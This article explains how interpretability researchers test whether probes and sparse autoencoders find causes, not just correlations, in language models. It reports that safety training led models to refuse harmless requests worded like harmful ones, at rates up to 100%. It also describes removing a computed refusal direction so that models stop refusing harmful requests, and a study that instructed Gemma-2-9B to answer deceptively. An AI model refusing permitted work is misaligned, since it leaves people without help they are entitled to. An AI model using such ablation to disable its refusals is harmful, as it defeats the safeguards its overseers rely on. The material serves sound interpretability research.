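# Can interpretability methods based on correlations identify causal structure in AI models?

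## What separates a correlation from a cause inside a model?

Interpretability is the study of how trained AI models arrive at their outputs. Mechanistic interpretability studies the numbers a model computes between input and output, and tries to establish what they do. The field exists because engineers design the training process, and the model's abilities emerge from it. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai et al., 2025) observes that developers almost never understand the mechanisms that training produces.

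In much interpretability work, researchers record a model's internal numbers on thousands of inputs and look for ones that rise when, say, the text concerns medicine or the model is about to refuse a request. These patterns are correlations. People usually want to know whether those numbers cause the model to refuse, so that changing them would change its behaviour. Medicine and economics have long dealt with the gap between correlation and cause, but neural networks are different because a researcher can read every number in the system and overwrite any of them.

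### How a prompt becomes a prediction

A neural network is a long calculation arranged in layers. Each layer takes a list of numbers from the layer before, forms weighted sums of them, adds a constant to each sum and passes the results through a simple non-linear function, often one that turns negative values into zero. Bleher (2026), in *The Tangled Web They Weave*, writes the rule for the plainest kind of network as

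a⁽ˡ⁾ = σ(W⁽ˡ⁾a⁽ˡ⁻¹⁾ + b⁽ˡ⁾)

Here a⁽ˡ⁾ is the activation of layer l, the list of numbers the network computes at that layer while processing an input. Each number is the value of one neuron. W⁽ˡ⁾ holds the weights, b⁽ˡ⁾ holds the constants called biases, and σ is the non-linear function. Training sets the weights and biases, which then stay fixed, while the activations change with each input.

A language model splits the prompt into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a list of numbers. Attention layers move information between positions in the text, while other layers work on each position separately, much as in the equation above. Each layer adds its result to a running total at each position. The model then converts the total at the last position into a probability for every token in its vocabulary. Software picks one token, appends it to the text, and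 runs the calculation again.

In *Pretty Linear Liars*, Emneby, Yocum and Allen (2026) gave Llama-2-7B, an openly available model from Meta, prompts made of a person's name and the words "was born in 19". They studied the model's probabilities for the ten digits that could come next. The activation they studied, at the last token of the name in layer 8, is a list of 4,096 numbers. None of these numbers is labelled "birth year", so researchers look for a direction, a weighted combination of the numbers that tracks the year, and propose it as the model's code for that concept. "Feature" is a looser term for any direction, neuron or learned unit that someone proposes as a meaningful part of what the model represents.

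### Two kinds of training correlation

Developers train a model on data, and researchers later train a tool on the model's activations. Correlations enter at both steps and raise different problems at each.

Correlations in a model's training data shape what the model computes. Sharkey and colleagues mention image classifiers that identified fish by the fingers of the anglers holding them. Safety training has a similar side effect on language models. Developers show the model harmful requests paired with refusals, and it may then also refuse harmless questions that share words with dangerous ones. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026) gives the example of an ordinary programming question, "How to kill a python process".

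In *Deactivating Refusal Triggers*, Xue, Qi and colleagues (2026) measured how often safety training makes a model refuse harmless requests that are worded like harmful ones. They took harmful requests from a safety-training set and had GPT-4o remove the harmful intent while keeping the rest of the wording. A request about breaking into a locked filing cabinet to steal documents became one about opening a filing cabinet legally and securely. An "uncensored" version of Llama 3 refused 3.63% of these harmless rewrites. After further training on only the harmful requests, paired with refusals, it refused 100% of them. That figure is weak evidence by itself, since a model trained only on refusals may come to refuse almost anything. But the rate was still 71.37% when the training also included harmless requests with helpful answers. It fell to 45.38% when the researchers reworded the harmless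 rewrites so loosely that several details dropped out, which suggests that much of the effect depends on closeness to the original wording.

Asking about a filing cabinet causes the retrained model to refuse, even though it does not make a request harmful. A correlation that is spurious in the world can therefore be a genuine cause in a model trained on it, and a tool that identified this cause would be describing the model correctly.

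The other kind of correlation is in the data researchers use to fit the tool. Suppose they want to find how a model represents refusal, and they collect prompts on which it refuses every harmful request and answers every harmless one. The labels "harmful" and "refused" then match on every prompt, so a predictor trained on one predicts the other equally well. Yet a model can represent the two concepts separately. *HARC* (2026) follows earlier work in treating recognition of harmful content and commitment to refuse as distinct directions. It extracts the harmfulness direction at the last token of the user's instruction and the refusal direction at a later token. Emneby and colleagues found a more serious failure than confusing two concepts, in which the fitted direction predicts well but has almost no effect on the model's output.

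*The Quest for the Right Mediator*, a survey by Mueller, Brinkmann and colleagues (2026), opens with a question that both kinds of correlation bear on. When a model refuses a request, does it rely on an internal concept of toxicity, or on superficial features that often accompany toxicity, such as the mention of a particular demographic group? The model may behave the same way in either case on familiar prompts, but it is likely to remain safe when the prompts change only if it relies on the concept of toxicity.

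### Seeing, doing and imagining

The computer scientist Judea Pearl sorted causal questions into three levels, formally called association, intervention and counterfactual. *Generalizing Causal Decision-Making* (2026) labels them seeing, doing and imagining. What a doctor can infer about a disease from a symptom is a question of association. Whether an aspirin will cure a headache is a question of intervention. Whether a headache that has gone would have gone without the aspirin is a counterfactual question. *A Distributional Perspective on Pearl's Causal Hierarchy* (2026) notes that interventional questions typically look forward and counterfactual ones look back. Information at a higher level can answer questions at a lower one, but *Multi-Level Causal Embeddings* (2026) adds that the reverse does not hold in general. For example, records of who took aspirin and who felt better do not establish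 what the aspirin did without further assumptions.

In *Position*, Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) apply the scheme to refusal in a language model. The outcome y is 1 if the model refuses and 0 if it complies, and h is the model's internal state at some layer, either the raw activation or the same activation expressed in other coordinates.

Association means that h predicts y, or p(y | h) ≠ p(y). Among prompts that put the layer in state h, refusals are more or less common than they are overall. Refusal is then decodable from that layer, meaning that a predictor can recover it from the activations. According to Joshi and colleagues, association supports only this conclusion. It does not establish that the layer computes refusal, or even that the model represents refusal there, because an earlier layer might encode some other concept that affects both h and the refusal.

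In an intervention, the researcher sets a layer's state to h′, regardless of what the prompt would have produced there, and lets the rest of the calculation run. The resulting probability of refusal is written p(y | do(h = h′)), where "do" indicates that the state was set rather than observed. Setting the state removes its dependence on the prompt, whereas conditioning on h selects the prompts that lead to h, along with everything else those prompts have in common.

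An invented example shows how much the two quantities can differ. A model receives 1,000 prompts, half of them harmful, and refuses exactly the harmful half. Some number in a middle layer is high on the harmful prompts and low on the others, so the probability of refusal given a high value is 1, against 0.5 overall. Suppose we then force the number high on all 1,000 prompts. If later layers use it to trigger refusals, the count of refusals rises from 500 towards 1,000. If they use it only to make the tone sober, the count stays at 500, and p(y = 1 | do(high)) is 0.5. Recordings made before the intervention are the same in both cases, so they can't show how later layers use the number.

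In 2024 work summarised in *HARC*, Arditi and colleagues ran a real version of this experiment. They computed a refusal direction by subtracting the average activation on harmless prompts from the average on harmful ones. Removing the direction stopped models from refusing harmful requests, and adding it made them refuse harmless ones. Mueller and colleagues describe the usual way to quantify such a result, called the indirect effect. It is the difference in some measure of the output, such as the probability of a refusal, between a normal run and a run with the altered value.

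This supports the claim that changing the model at this place changes refusal under the tested conditions. According to Joshi and colleagues, it does not support calling the direction *the* refusal mechanism or expecting the effect to hold against new jailbreaks (prompts that get around safety training). In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026) computed 11 refusal directions from different sets of prompts, including dangerous requests, incomplete requests and requests beyond the model's abilities. In Gemma-2-9B, a Google model, the typical similarity between two of these directions was 0.4 to 0.6, where 1 means identical and 0 means perpendicular, and some pairs were close to perpendicular. Yet pushing the model along any of them had nearly the same effect, increasing refusals of both harmful and harmless prompts. Changing refusal with one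 direction therefore does not show that it is *the* refusal mechanism.

Counterfactual questions concern one case that has already occurred. For example, a prompt x₀ has jailbroken the model while the layer was in state h₀. The researcher wants to find a state h′ that would have made the model refuse, meaning that y under h ← h′, on input x₀, is a refusal. The answer supports a claim about that one run and may not hold for the next prompt.

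Pearl's method for answering a counterfactual question has three steps, which Joshi and colleagues illustrate with a model that completes "The Eiffel Tower is in" with "Paris". The first step, abduction, is to infer the background factors that produced the observed run. The second, action, is to replace the state of a layer, say layer 5, with its state on "The Colosseum is in". The third, prediction, is to run the model forward with the background factors held fixed and read off the answer, perhaps "Rome". In their view, the standard experiments on model internals carry out only the action step, and most counterfactual claims in the field are interventional results worded as counterfactuals.

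Joshi and colleagues annotated 186 claims from 50 interpretability papers, comparing the level of evidence each method provides with the level implied by verbs such as "encodes" or "mediates". About half the claims could be read as stronger than the evidence supported. This was a pilot study, and they acknowledge that the verbs may reflect habit more than assertion. The study measured how easily a reader could be misled, not how many of the findings are wrong.

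### A system with known wiring

Causal inference developed around systems that researchers cannot look inside. An epidemiologist can see who smokes and who falls ill but cannot order people to smoke, and so has to infer from partial data which variables affect which. Neuroscientists can measure the brain itself, but coarsely. *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026) points out that the smallest unit in a typical brain scan, a cube of 27 cubic millimetres, averages the activity of hundreds of thousands of neurons.

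Anyone who has a language model's weights avoids these difficulties. They can measure each neuron exactly, repeat a run as often as they like and change any value. They also have the causal graph, which shows what acts on what, because the network's computation graph is, as Mueller and colleagues observe, by definition the complete causal graph from input to output. Some causal experiments are therefore pointless. For example, Bleher notes that intervening on single neurons shows only that each one affects the neurons downstream of it, which is already known from the architecture.

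Researchers at the Stanford AI Lab find it somewhat paradoxical that one can trace every operation in a network and still be unable to say whether it treats all groups fairly or is safe to deploy. Those questions concern variables at a higher level than single neurons, such as harm, honesty or a person's birth year, and these variables are not labeled in the weights.

In their toy example, a small network with three hidden neurons correctly adds three numbers. One hypothesis is that it adds the first two inputs and then adds the third, but seeing all the weights doesn't settle whether it does. On the inputs 1, 3 and 5, the intermediate sum would be 4 and the total 9. On 4, 5 and 6, the intermediate sum would be 9. Replacing the 4 in the first calculation with this 9 would give a total of 9 + 5 = 14. If a certain hidden neuron holds the intermediate sum, then copying its value from the second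 run into the first should make the network output 14 too. If the network outputs something else, the hypothesis is wrong about that neuron.

A researcher can check every candidate in a network with three hidden neurons, but in a large model a variable may be spread over many neurons, and there are far too many possible matches between neurons and concepts to check them all. Mueller and colleagues therefore define the field's main task as finding a mapping from the network's components to a smaller, higher-level causal graph that explains some behaviour.

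The known wiring also matters for counterfactuals. Joshi and colleagues say that experiments on internals lack the structural model that abduction and prediction require, which seems too strict. For raw activations, the network itself is that model. The input is recorded, and the calculation has no hidden noise except the random draw that picks each token, which a researcher can avoid by looking at the probabilities. *Multi-Level Causal Embeddings* notes that a fully specified causal model is enough for counterfactual reasoning, and a network with known weights is about as fully specified as any system gets. Rerunning the Eiffel Tower prompt with one layer's activations replaced therefore shows what the model would have computed with those activations.

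Their objection is much stronger when the claim is about a concept. The claim "Had the model recognised the harm, it would have refused" requires someone to specify which numbers make up the recognition and what else should stay the same when those numbers change. The weights do not determine either choice. Joshi and colleagues themselves say it is an open research question under what conditions an experiment of this kind amounts to a true counterfactual in a language model.

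### Faithful and plausible explanations

Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, distinguished two properties of explanations that researchers had often conflated. Plausibility is how convincing an explanation is to people, and faithfulness is how accurately it reflects the process by which the model reached its output. "The model refused because the request was dangerous" is a highly plausible explanation, but it is unfaithful if the model refused because of stock phrases about filing cabinets. A plausible but unfaithful explanation may be worse than none in a higher-stakes case such as Jacovi and Goldberg's own example, in which a judge sees a prediction that a defendant will reoffend and takes the accompanying explanation to be the model's actual reasoning.

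They argue that people cannot check whether an explanation is faithful by inspecting it, because anyone who already knew how the model worked would not need an explanation. A useful explanation is not necessarily faithful either. They imagine a system that highlights random meaningful words when the model is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users would learn to trust the nicer-looking explanations and would make better decisions, even though every highlight misrepresented how the model worked.

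Jacovi and Goldberg also warned against treating faithfulness as all or nothing. An explanation is an approximation that leaves something out, so there is always some input on which it fails. They asked for measures of how faithful an explanation is for a given model, task and set of inputs. Six years later, the field has no agreed measure. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), a doctoral thesis, reports that researchers rely on various indirect tests that rest on different assumptions, and that the results can vary across tasks and models.

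### The main tools

A probe is a small predictor trained to read a concept, such as whether a statement is true, from a model's activations. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a separate network trained to rebuild activations from a few active units chosen from a large set, in the hope that each unit stands for one concept. A transcoder is a similar network that predicts a layer's output from its input, also through a few active units. All three are fitted to recorded activations, so on their own they show only associations. Mueller and colleagues call SAEs correlational for this reason, but credit them with revealing concepts that nobody had thought to look for.

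Activation patching is an intervention in which the researcher copies an internal value from one run of the model into another. For instance, the researcher might copy a value from the run on "the capital of Italy is" into the run on "the capital of France is" and check whether the answer moves from Paris towards Rome.

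## If a probe can read a concept, does the model use it?

Suppose a company screens résumés with a language model, and a probe recovers each applicant's gender from the model's activations. Whether this is a problem depends on whether the screening score would change if the applicant's gender did. *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations* (Fel, Kowal et al., 2026) uses this case to distinguish the concepts a model represents from the concepts it relies on. A model can represent gender without using it to score applicants, and a probe might be equally accurate whether or not the model uses it.

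### How researchers train a probe

Researchers first run the model on inputs with known labels and record the activation at one layer and token. They then fit a predictor from activations to labels, leaving the model itself unchanged. For a quantity such as a birth year, a linear probe predicts

f̂ = w · a + b

where a is the activation, w is a list with one weight for each number in it, b is a constant and f̂ is the predicted value. The simplest fitting method, ordinary least squares, chooses the w and b that make the sum of squared errors as small as possible. When the labels are categories, the probe computes one weighted sum per category and converts the sums into probabilities. Researchers usually finish by measuring accuracy on examples they kept out of the fitting.

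Training the probe gives an accuracy figure and a direction, defined by the probe's weights w. The accuracy does not by itself show that the model uses the concept, and the direction may not be how the model represents it.

### Information that is present and information that is used

An early worry was that a probe might learn the task by itself and reveal little about the model. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, tested this on ELMo, a language model from 2018. They trained probes to predict which of 45 part-of-speech tags applied to each word. For comparison, they assigned each word a random tag that stayed the same wherever the word occurred, and trained the same kinds of probe to predict those tags. Random tags have no linguistic content, so a probe can only get them right by recognising the word and memorising its tag.

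A linear probe scored 97.2% on the real tags and 71.2% on the random ones. A probe with a hidden layer of 1,000 units scored 97.3% and 92.8%, so its success on the real tags was weak evidence about ELMo. Hewitt and Liang called the difference between a probe's scores on real and random tags its selectivity. Shrinking the hidden layer to 10 units raised selectivity from 4.5 points to 16.6 with almost no loss of accuracy on the real tags. Dropout, the most popular way of restraining such probes, did not reliably raise selectivity.

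High selectivity suggests that the information comes from the activations, but the model may still not use it. In *Amnesic Probing*, Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) tested for use by removing the information and measuring how much the model's predictions worsened. They worked with BERT, a Google model trained to fill in missing words. They trained a linear probe for a property, deleted the part of every activation that lay along the probe's directions, and trained a new probe on what remained. They repeated this until no linear probe did noticeably better than always guessing the most common label, then passed the altered activations to BERT's word-prediction layer. As a control, they deleted the same number of random directions.

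With intact activations, BERT predicted 94.12% of words correctly. Removing fine-grained part-of-speech information deleted 585 of its 768 dimensions and cut accuracy to 12.31%. Deleting 585 random dimensions as a control cut accuracy to 56.47%, because so few dimensions were left. When Elazar and colleagues supplied the correct tags separately and retrained the last step, accuracy recovered to 92.68%, which suggests that losing the tag information caused most of the drop in accuracy.

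Phrase boundaries gave the opposite result. A probe identified the start of a phrase with 85% accuracy, against 59% for always guessing the more common answer, but removing this information slightly raised word prediction accuracy, from 94.00% to 94.21%. Across the six properties tested, probe accuracy did not correlate with the drop in word prediction accuracy after removal (p = 0.871), though six is a small sample.

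Calling the phrase boundaries "unused" is probably too strong. In those runs, BERT could see the word it was predicting. When the researchers hid the word, as in most of BERT's training, removing information about phrase ends lowered accuracy from 57.71% to 56.19%, while random removal lowered it only to 57.27%. Elazar and colleagues also suggest that an earlier layer may have already used the boundaries.

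Finding no effect with this method is weaker evidence than finding a large one. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) point out in their survey of the field, *Understanding AI from the Inside*, that a model may hold a second copy of the information or reach the same answer in another way. The deletion can also be incomplete. In vision models, Fel and colleagues found that after everything a linear probe can read is removed, a predictor that uses squares and products of the activations may still recover the concept.

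Researchers can also look for unused information by probing a model on questions it gets wrong. In *Attention Deficits in Language Models*, Karim, Sheaib and colleagues (2026) tested Qwen2.5-3B, a small model from Alibaba. Each prompt assigned one word to KEY1, continued with 256 tokens of filler, assigned another word to KEY2 and then asked for KEY1. When the model named a wrong word from the list of about 50 candidates, a linear probe on the last layer recovered the right one 74% of the time, compared with 2% by chance. Karim and colleagues describe the answer as present but not used. But the last layer's activation directly sets every candidate's score, so the right word may have been a close runner-up. If so, the model did use the information, but other influences raised a wrong word's score even higher.

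### Why least squares picks the wrong direction

Even when a model uses a concept, the probe's direction can be nearly perpendicular to the one the model uses. Emneby and colleagues attribute this to the arithmetic of least squares.

They first re-express the activations along their principal components, which are perpendicular directions whose values do not correlate with each other across the dataset. In these coordinates the probe's weight on each direction can be worked out separately. Take one direction, and let z_j be its value on example j and f_j the quantity to be predicted, both measured from their averages. The probe chooses the weight w that minimises

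Σ (w z_j − f_j)² + λw²

The first term is the squared error and the second is a penalty on large weights. Ordinary least squares has no penalty (λ = 0). With a positive λ the method is called ridge regression, a common form of regularisation. Setting the derivative with respect to w to zero and dividing through by the number of examples, n, gives

w = covariance / (variance + λ/n)

where the covariance is between the direction and the target, and the variance is that of the direction itself.

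In a sample of n examples, a direction unrelated to the target will still covary with it slightly by chance. If the direction and the target have standard deviations σ_v and σ_f, the typical size of this covariance is σ_v σ_f/√n. Without a penalty, the probe divides it by σ_v², so the typical weight is σ_f/(σ_v√n), which grows without limit as σ_v approaches zero. The penalty prevents this by keeping the divisor from falling below λ/n.

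For example, a probe might be trained on 10,000 samples with a target whose standard deviation is 1. A noise direction with a standard deviation of 0.001 typically has a chance covariance with the target of 0.001 × 1/√10,000, or 0.00001. Its variance is 0.000001, so least squares gives it a weight of about 10. A real direction with variance 1 and covariance 0.5 gets a weight of 0.5. With only these two directions, the probe would point about 87° away from the real one. Adding a penalty with λ/n = 0.01 reduces the noise weight to about 0.001 and the real weight only to 0.495.

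The unpenalised probe in this example still predicts well. The noise direction has twenty times the weight of the real direction, but its value is typically only 0.001, so it shifts the prediction by about 0.01, while the real direction shifts it by about 0.5. The noise therefore hardly affects the probe's accuracy, but it does affect an intervention, which depends on the probe's direction. Suppose two inputs differ by 1 along the real direction, and a researcher copies the component along the probe's direction from one run into the other. The activation then moves by only about 0.0025 along the real direction, and the output barely changes.

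Statisticians have known about this instability for decades, mostly as a cause of poor prediction on new data. Emneby and colleagues are concerned with its effect on interventions. They show that unpenalised probes tend to fit noise, but they do not prove that ridge regression finds the directions a model uses. A penalty would also suppress a low-variance direction that the model uses.

### Two models where the right answer is known

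Emneby and colleagues tested the argument on a toy transformer and on Llama-2-7B. Their reference method was distributed alignment search (DAS), which learns directions by optimising the results of interventions.

The four-layer toy model predicts symbols produced by a process that moves among three hidden states. To predict the next symbol as well as possible, a model has to track each state's probability given the symbols so far. These three probabilities were the probe's target. Because the process is fully known, the researchers could calculate what the model should output after any change to these probabilities.

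For Llama-2-7B, the target was a person's birth year. The researchers ran the model on two prompts, for example one about someone born in the 1920s and another about someone born in the 1980s. They copied the component along the candidate direction from the second run into the first and checked whether the predicted decade moved towards the 1980s. The errors below are mean squared errors, so lower is better.

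| Direction | Prediction error | Error after intervention | Angle from DAS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toy model, unregularised probe | 0.000095 | 0.214 | 89.8° |
| Toy model, ridge probe | 0.0040 | 0.0020 | 28.9° |
| Toy model, DAS | 0.0032 | 0.0019 | 0° |
| Llama-2-7B, unregularised probe | 0.067 | 13.7 | 84.7° |
| Llama-2-7B, ridge probe | 0.25 | 7.1 | 26.3° |
| Llama-2-7B, DAS | 0.69 | 6.4 | 0° |

In both models, the direction of the most predictive probe was almost perpendicular to the one DAS found, and changing the activation along the probe's direction did almost nothing. The researchers would have got the same 13.7 on Llama-2-7B by leaving the activation alone. To check whether a useful direction was spread thinly over many of the probe's components, they used DAS to search the 100 components with the largest weights, and found no combination that changed the output.

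Chance covariance cannot explain the toy result, because the researchers fitted that probe on every possible sequence of up to eight symbols and so had no sampling noise. Some directions with very little variance must covary with the target for another reason, which Emneby and colleagues do not identify. The formula inflates this covariance just as it inflates noise. A single direction with almost no variance held 91.5% of the probe's squared weight.

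The ridge probe succeeds only partly on Llama-2-7B. Intervening with it cuts the squared error to about half the original, but the typical miss (the square root of that error) falls only from 3.7 to 2.7 decades. DAS reduces it only to 2.5. Either the model's use of birth year is not confined to one direction at this layer and token, or a single swap is too crude to change it fully.

### What a truth probe reads and what moves the answer

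In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) gave Gemma-2-9B factual statements, told it to answer deceptively and had it reply True or False. A probe's direction separated true statements from false ones with an AUROC of 0.98. AUROC is the chance that a probe scores a random positive example above a random negative one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect.

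A sparse autoencoder split the activations into 16,384 features, which were then ranked in two ways. The first ranking measured how closely each feature's direction lined up with the probe's weights. The second measured how much a tiny change in the feature would alter the model's preference for True over False. The two rankings shared only 2 of their top 16 features and 22 of their top 200. This overlap of around 12% is small, though far above chance, which would give about 2 shared features in the top 200.

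The researchers then subtracted the contributions of different groups of features from the activation and counted how often the answer flipped. Removing 16 features near the top of both rankings flipped 13% of answers, and removing 54 flipped 27%. Removing similar numbers of features that only the probe ranked highly flipped 6%, and removing random features flipped 1%. But removing the probe-only features shifted the probe's score about five times as much as removing the shared ones.

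The 27% comes from a favourable group size. Over five repeats with 23 shared features, the average effect was 10.5% for shared features and 5.9% for probe-only ones. When the researchers chose the features on half the statements and tested them on the other half, the figures were 12.2% and 8.5%. Shared features had the larger effect each time, but it was less than twice that of the probe-only features.

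Removing the probe's entire direction did affect the model here, flipping 18.1% of answers. But the probe's weights were a poor guide to which features matter, because a feature can line up closely with the probe and rarely be active. Similarly, in the worked example above, the direction with the largest weight contributed least. When Tiwari and colleagues instead chose 16 features by how much they contributed to the probe's score, removing them flipped 17.6% of answers. The second ranking was not a good guide by itself either, as its top 16 features flipped only 5.4%.

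They left out a logistic probe, which predicts a category, because its weights were too unstable. Its training accuracy stayed between 98% and 100% whatever the strength of the penalty, but its most heavily weighted features changed. They compared the top 30 without a penalty to the top 30 with the strongest one, and only 7% of the features on either list were on both. Anyone using that probe to explain the model would get a different explanation for each penalty, and accuracy would give little reason to prefer one.

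In one test of 800 statements, removing 16 shared features changed 86 answers from True to False and only 4 from False to True, and accuracy fell from 40% to 33%. The features influence which word the model outputs, but removing them did not make the model honest.

### Causal influence that a probe misses

Probes can also miss information that a model uses. In *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa*, Huang and Chang (2025) trained a vision transformer to count black squares and rectangles until it made no errors on their images. A vision transformer cuts a picture into patches and processes each as a token. An additional token, called CLS, gathers information from the whole picture for the final prediction.

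In one experiment, researchers used two pictures, the first with objects A and B and the second with only A. They copied the activation of A's token at a middle layer from the first run into the second, and the model's count rose from 1 to 2. Object A looks the same in both pictures, so its token must have carried some information about the rest of the scene. But linear probes on object tokens in the middle layers did not recover the count reliably. Probe accuracy passed 90% only in the last layers, where copying the tokens no longer changed the model's answer.

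The CLS token showed a similar mismatch. A probe could read the count from it with over 90% accuracy by the middle layers, but copying the token's activation changed the answer only in the final layers. Huang and Chang suggest that the middle layers are still writing to the CLS token, in which case later writing would override whatever a researcher puts there. An activation can therefore seem inert at one layer even though the model uses the same token later.

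The evidence that the count is hard to decode from the object tokens is weaker than the evidence that those tokens have causal influence. Huang and Chang fitted their probes on about 750 of their 1,000 images, and each activation has 768 numbers. A larger dataset or a non-linear probe might have read the count better. Still, the CLS probe did well with the same amount of data, so the count was at least harder to read from the object tokens. The copying experiments also suggest that the object tokens held incomplete information about the count. When the researchers copied a rectangle's token from a picture with three objects into one with only the rectangle, the count rose to 2 but never to 3. They report the same general pattern in 20 pairs of pictures, all tested on one trained model.

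Low probe accuracy is therefore weak evidence that a layer plays no part in a behaviour. A researcher who used probes to decide where to intervene would have skipped the object tokens in the middle layers, even though intervening there changed the count.

### Does a better probe solve the problem?

Defenders of probing can argue that many of these failures come from poor probes, and that a well-regularised probe that performs well on new data will usually find something the model uses. *A Capitulation Direction Emerges With Scale and Is Causally Load-Bearing* (Aamir and Bin Adil, 2026) offers some support for this. It examines capitulation, in which a model gives a correct answer and then abandons it when the user objects.

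They asked eight models trivia questions and objected to their answers in four ways, such as expressing doubt or citing an expert. For each question on which a model gave in to some objections and resisted others, they subtracted its average activation when it resisted from its average when it gave in. The average of these differences was the capitulation direction. They measured how well the direction separated the two outcomes on held-out questions, and decided in advance that an AUROC below 0.70 was too low to be usable. The direction did not reach 0.70 in any model smaller than 7 billion parameters.

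Aamir and Bin Adil removed the direction at every layer in three models and counted how often correct answers changed to wrong ones. In Qwen2.5-7B, where the probe's AUROC was 0.778, the rate fell by 4.8 percentage points (95% interval 1.2 to 8.3), about a quarter of its original value. It rose by 1.4 points in Llama-3.1-8B, where the AUROC was 0.710, and fell by 2.1 points in Qwen2.5-1.5B, where it was 0.632, but the intervals for both changes include zero. They conclude that the quality of a probe predicts whether its direction matters causally. Whether or not they are right, the Qwen2.5-1.5B result shows that a direction can pass a test of statistical significance even when removing it has no clear effect.

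Three models are too few to establish the general claim. The 2.1-point fall in the smallest model is within sampling error of the 4.8-point fall in Qwen2.5-7B, so those two results do not show that the better probe had the larger effect. Llama-3.1-8B's result clearly differs from Qwen2.5-7B's, but the models come from different developers and differ in much more than AUROC. A fourth model, Qwen2.5-14B, also passed the threshold, with a score of 0.720, but the researchers postponed its removal test to save money.

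Other results count against the reply. The phrase-boundary probe on BERT, the final-layer object probes in the counting model and the unregularised probe on the toy transformer were all accurate, but intervening on what they read had little or no effect. *Decodable but Not Corrected by Fixed Residual-Stream Linear Steering* (2026), a study of medical errors by language models, found a correlation of −0.002 between the probe's confidence on each question and the effect of pushing the model along a fixed direction. In this setting, the probe's confidence did not predict whether the intervention would work. This result concerns confidence on single questions rather than a probe's overall quality, so it does not directly contradict Aamir and Bin Adil.

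*Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026) reports a similar failure with probes that predict whether a model's answer will be correct. Its author tried seven ways of choosing a direction to push along, including the probe's weights and the difference between average activations on right and wrong answers. None consistently improved success on new questions, though the tests were small. Correctness may be an unusually hard case, because a probe can predict errors by detecting that a question is difficult, and there may be no direction that makes a difficult question easy.

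The case for regularisation is stronger because it removes an identified fault, but the size of the penalty still has to be chosen. Emneby and colleagues fitted ridge probes at a range of penalties and kept the one whose interventions worked best. The more common practice is to keep the probe that predicts best on new data. On Llama-2-7B, that would at least have ruled out the unregularised probe, whose error rose from 0.05 on the examples used for fitting to 0.38 on new ones, while the ridge probe's rose only from 0.27 to 0.28. On the toy transformer, it would have selected the unregularised probe, which had less than a tenth of the ridge probe's error on new sequences, even though changing the activation along the unregularised probe's directions had virtually no effect on the output. The success of the ridge probes in this study therefore depended partly on using interventions to choose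 the penalty, which a researcher with only recorded activations could not have done.

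## Do sparse autoencoders find the parts a model works with?

Unlike a probe, which can only find concepts that someone has thought to label, a sparse autoencoder needs no labels. Researchers train it on a model's activations, and it produces tens of thousands of candidate features for them to interpret. They turned to this method because the model's neurons, the obvious units to study, seemed to mix unrelated concepts.

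### Why neurons seemed unreadable

The best-known example of a polysemantic neuron, one that responds to unrelated things, comes from InceptionV1, an early image-recognition model. The neuron responded both to cat faces and to the fronts of cars. Neurons in language models seemed even harder to interpret. *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an October 2026 essay by Cammarata, describes two attempts to interpret them in 2023. Anthropic researchers rated neurons in a small one-layer model on a 14-point scale, and the median neuron scored 0, meaning the rater could not form any hypothesis about it. A project that Cammarata started at OpenAI found about 1.7% of neurons interpretable by its most generous measure.

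The leading explanation was superposition, the hypothesis that a network represents more features than it has neurons by giving each feature its own direction. A layer with n neurons has room for only n perpendicular directions, but for far more directions that are nearly perpendicular. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, write the hypothesis as

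x = Σ aⱼfⱼ

where x is the activation, fⱼ is the direction of feature j, and aⱼ is how strongly that feature is present. There are many more features than numbers in x, but on any one input most of the aⱼ are zero.

The smallest example has two neurons and three concepts, whose directions are 120° apart. If only the first concept is present, at strength 1, measuring the activation along the three directions gives 1, −0.5 and −0.5. Setting the negative values to zero leaves 1, 0 and 0, which is correct. Two neurons can therefore store three concepts without error as long as only one concept appears at a time. If two appear together at strength 1, each reads as 0.5, and if all three do, they cancel out. Looking at the neurons one by one would be confusing, because each neuron changes with at least two of the concepts, however the three directions are rotated.

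### How a sparse autoencoder separates the mixture

The first half of an SAE, the encoder, computes

z = f(Wᵉⁿᶜx + bᵉⁿᶜ)

where z holds one value for each of the SAE's units and f sets most of these values to zero. The second half, the decoder, rebuilds the activation:

x̂ = Wᵈᵉᶜz + bᵈᵉᶜ

Each unit's column in Wᵈᵉᶜ is a direction in the model's activations. The SAE rebuilds an activation by multiplying each direction by its unit's value, then adding up the results and a constant. For Gemma-2-2B, whose activations have 2,304 numbers, Korznikov and colleagues trained SAEs with 73,728 units, of which 80 to 320 were active on a typical token.

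Training adjusts both halves to minimise the average of

‖x − x̂‖² + λ‖z‖₁

The first term is the squared error of the reconstruction. The second is the sum of the units' values, weighted by λ. Without the second term, the SAE could use thousands of units on every token, and training would not push it to separate anything. Many newer designs limit the number of active units directly. TopK, for example, keeps the k most active units on each token, while BatchTopK applies the limit across a batch of tokens.

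Neither term in the SAE's training loss depends on the model's later layers or its output, so training on the same recorded activations would produce the same SAE even if the rest of the model were deleted. The loss also gives very little weight to rare features. Leaving out a feature that is active on a fraction p of tokens, with strength a, adds roughly p × a² to the average squared error. Leaving out a feature active on one token in a million therefore adds almost nothing to the error, even if that feature switches the model into a different mode of behaviour.

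After training an SAE, researchers replace the model's real activation with the SAE's reconstruction and measure how much worse the model becomes at predicting text. This tests the reconstruction as a whole, but many different sets of units can add up to nearly the same reconstruction.

### Labels written by another model

Labeling 73,728 units by hand would take too long, so researchers have a language model do it. In the procedure Korznikov and colleagues followed, GPT-4o-mini receives up to 15 passages on which a unit is most active and writes a short description, such as "math expressions". A second copy then receives the description and 100 new passages. The unit is active on half of them, and the second copy has to identify which ones. The score is the share of passages it classifies correctly, so random guessing would score about 0.5.

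"Fuzzing" and "simulation" are other ways to score a label. In fuzzing, the scoring model sees passages with certain tokens marked and judges whether the unit is active on those tokens. In simulation, it predicts how active the unit is on each token, and the score is the correlation between the predicted and real values.

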